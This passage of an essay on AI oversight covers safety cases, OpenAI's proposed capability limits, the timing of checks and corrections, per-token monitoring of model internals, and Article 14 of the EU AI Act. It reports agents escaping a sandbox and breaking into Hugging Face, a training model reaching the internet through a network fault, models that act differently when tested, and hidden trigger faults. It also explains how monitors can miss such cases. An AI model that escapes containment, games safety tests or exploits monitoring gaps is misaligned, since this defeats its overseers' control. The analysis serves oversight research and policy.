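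These are sensible precautions, but a developer could take all of them and still not know the probability of serious harm. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) assessed current safety cases for advanced AI against the practice of safety-critical industries and found them limited. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, argued that AI companies lack the redundancy and careful planning of nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He also warned that models may recognise a safety test, behave well to get a good score, and act differently in real use. If he is right, the test results in a safety case can't on their own support a low limit on the probability of serious harm.

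OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed limits on the models themselves. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. They want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with companies required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each limit. For the first limit, the test would be whether people can still monitor how the model works. This resembles Christiano's comparison between overseer and program, because the case for safety would depend partly on how well people can follow what the model is doing.

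The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure a model's ability mainly by *perplexity*, a score for how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores that OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

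### Looking only as far as the next check

An overseer can manage a long run through repeated corrections if it can foresee what will happen until the next check and during the correction that follows. If each check comes c days after the last correction, and a correction takes r days, the forecast has to be accurate for c + r days, however long the whole run is.

Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts. Each correction leaves the books wrong by $1, and the error then doubles every day. The company can tolerate an error of up to $100, which the error reaches after log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 days. An auditor checks the books four days after each correction and takes two more days to correct them.

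On day 4, the auditor finds an error of $16. By day 6 it has grown to $64, and the auditor resets it to $1. This cycle happens 60 times in a 360-day run, and the error never exceeds $64. Without any checks, it would pass $1 billion on day 30. The auditor can keep the error this small even though nobody in this example can forecast the accounts a month ahead.

The plan leaves little room for delay. If corrections took four days instead of two, the error would reach $256 each time. If the auditor missed the error on day 4 and found it at a second check on day 8, it would reach $1,024 before the correction on day 10. An auditor who misses one error in 100 has about a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one in 60 checks.

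Even a perfectly careful auditor can catch an error too late if it is slow to become detectable. Suppose an error doubles every day and the auditor's method reveals only errors above $50. On day 4 the error is $16, so a check finds nothing. By day 8 it is $256, already more than the company can tolerate. Checking every day would reveal the error on day 6, at $64, but it would still reach $256 by the time the correction is finished on day 8. To stay within its limit, the company also has to correct errors faster or find a more sensitive test. Some faults in AI systems, such as a hidden response to a marker that nobody has typed yet, may give no sign for months, and checking more often during that time would not help.

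Irreversible acts are a different problem, because the auditor can't undo them. Suppose the agent has a one in 1,000 chance each day of sending the company's customer list to a stranger. Over 360 days, the chance that it does so at least once is 30 per cent, whether the auditor checks the records every week or every minute. The overseer must block or approve such an act before it happens, so it needs either a firm limit on what the agent can do or a good reason to think the agent won't try. In effect, the overseer has to meet one of the other two standards for this part of the agent's behaviour.

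OpenAI's rules for its own models rely heavily on repeated checks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software examines the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation it watches. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the likely violation is serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. For anything the software flags, the overseer therefore has to know what a model could do in about an hour, which is much easier to forecast than what it could do in a month.

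OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack with the new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training used a network fault to reach the internet, the system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

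The September case is better evidence than the replay, because it was live and the staff didn't know in advance what to look for. The replay covered an attack that OpenAI had already studied, with agents that were not trying to avoid this monitor. In both cases, the model had left the sandbox before anyone was alerted. That was tolerable in July only because the worst damage came more than a day later, whereas a model might need only a few seconds to send a stolen file to an outside computer.

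### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses what an overseer must know about *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in certain products. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

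The overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
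- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to know everything the system has learned. Someone who oversees a recruitment program needs to know, for example, that it is unreliable for applicants with foreign qualifications, but not every pattern it has found in past applications. The article also doesn't set a maximum probability of harm, though another part of the Act requires providers to judge that the remaining risks are acceptable.

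The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight comes closest to the standard of repeated checks, because it mostly concerns noticing trouble and stepping in. But it sets no general limit on how long people may take to do so. It also relies on people being able to reverse an output, which they can do by reopening a rejected job application but not after a payment to a fraudster. Irreversible acts need to be checked beforehand, and a stricter rule requires this for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

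Agents make several of these duties harder. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, used fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to study what overseeing an agent takes in practice. They also list adequate knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, and sufficient observation of it, as components of effective oversight. But they warn that agents work fast and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a chain of tasks. By the time a person presses the stop button, the agent may have altered data that other programs have already used.

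Providers and users of high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The requirements were due to apply to most of these systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

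A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt from Article 14 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an older system indefinitely without complying, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it. But even without a redesign, a system can become harder to oversee when its surroundings change, for instance when the people it deals with learn how to manipulate it.
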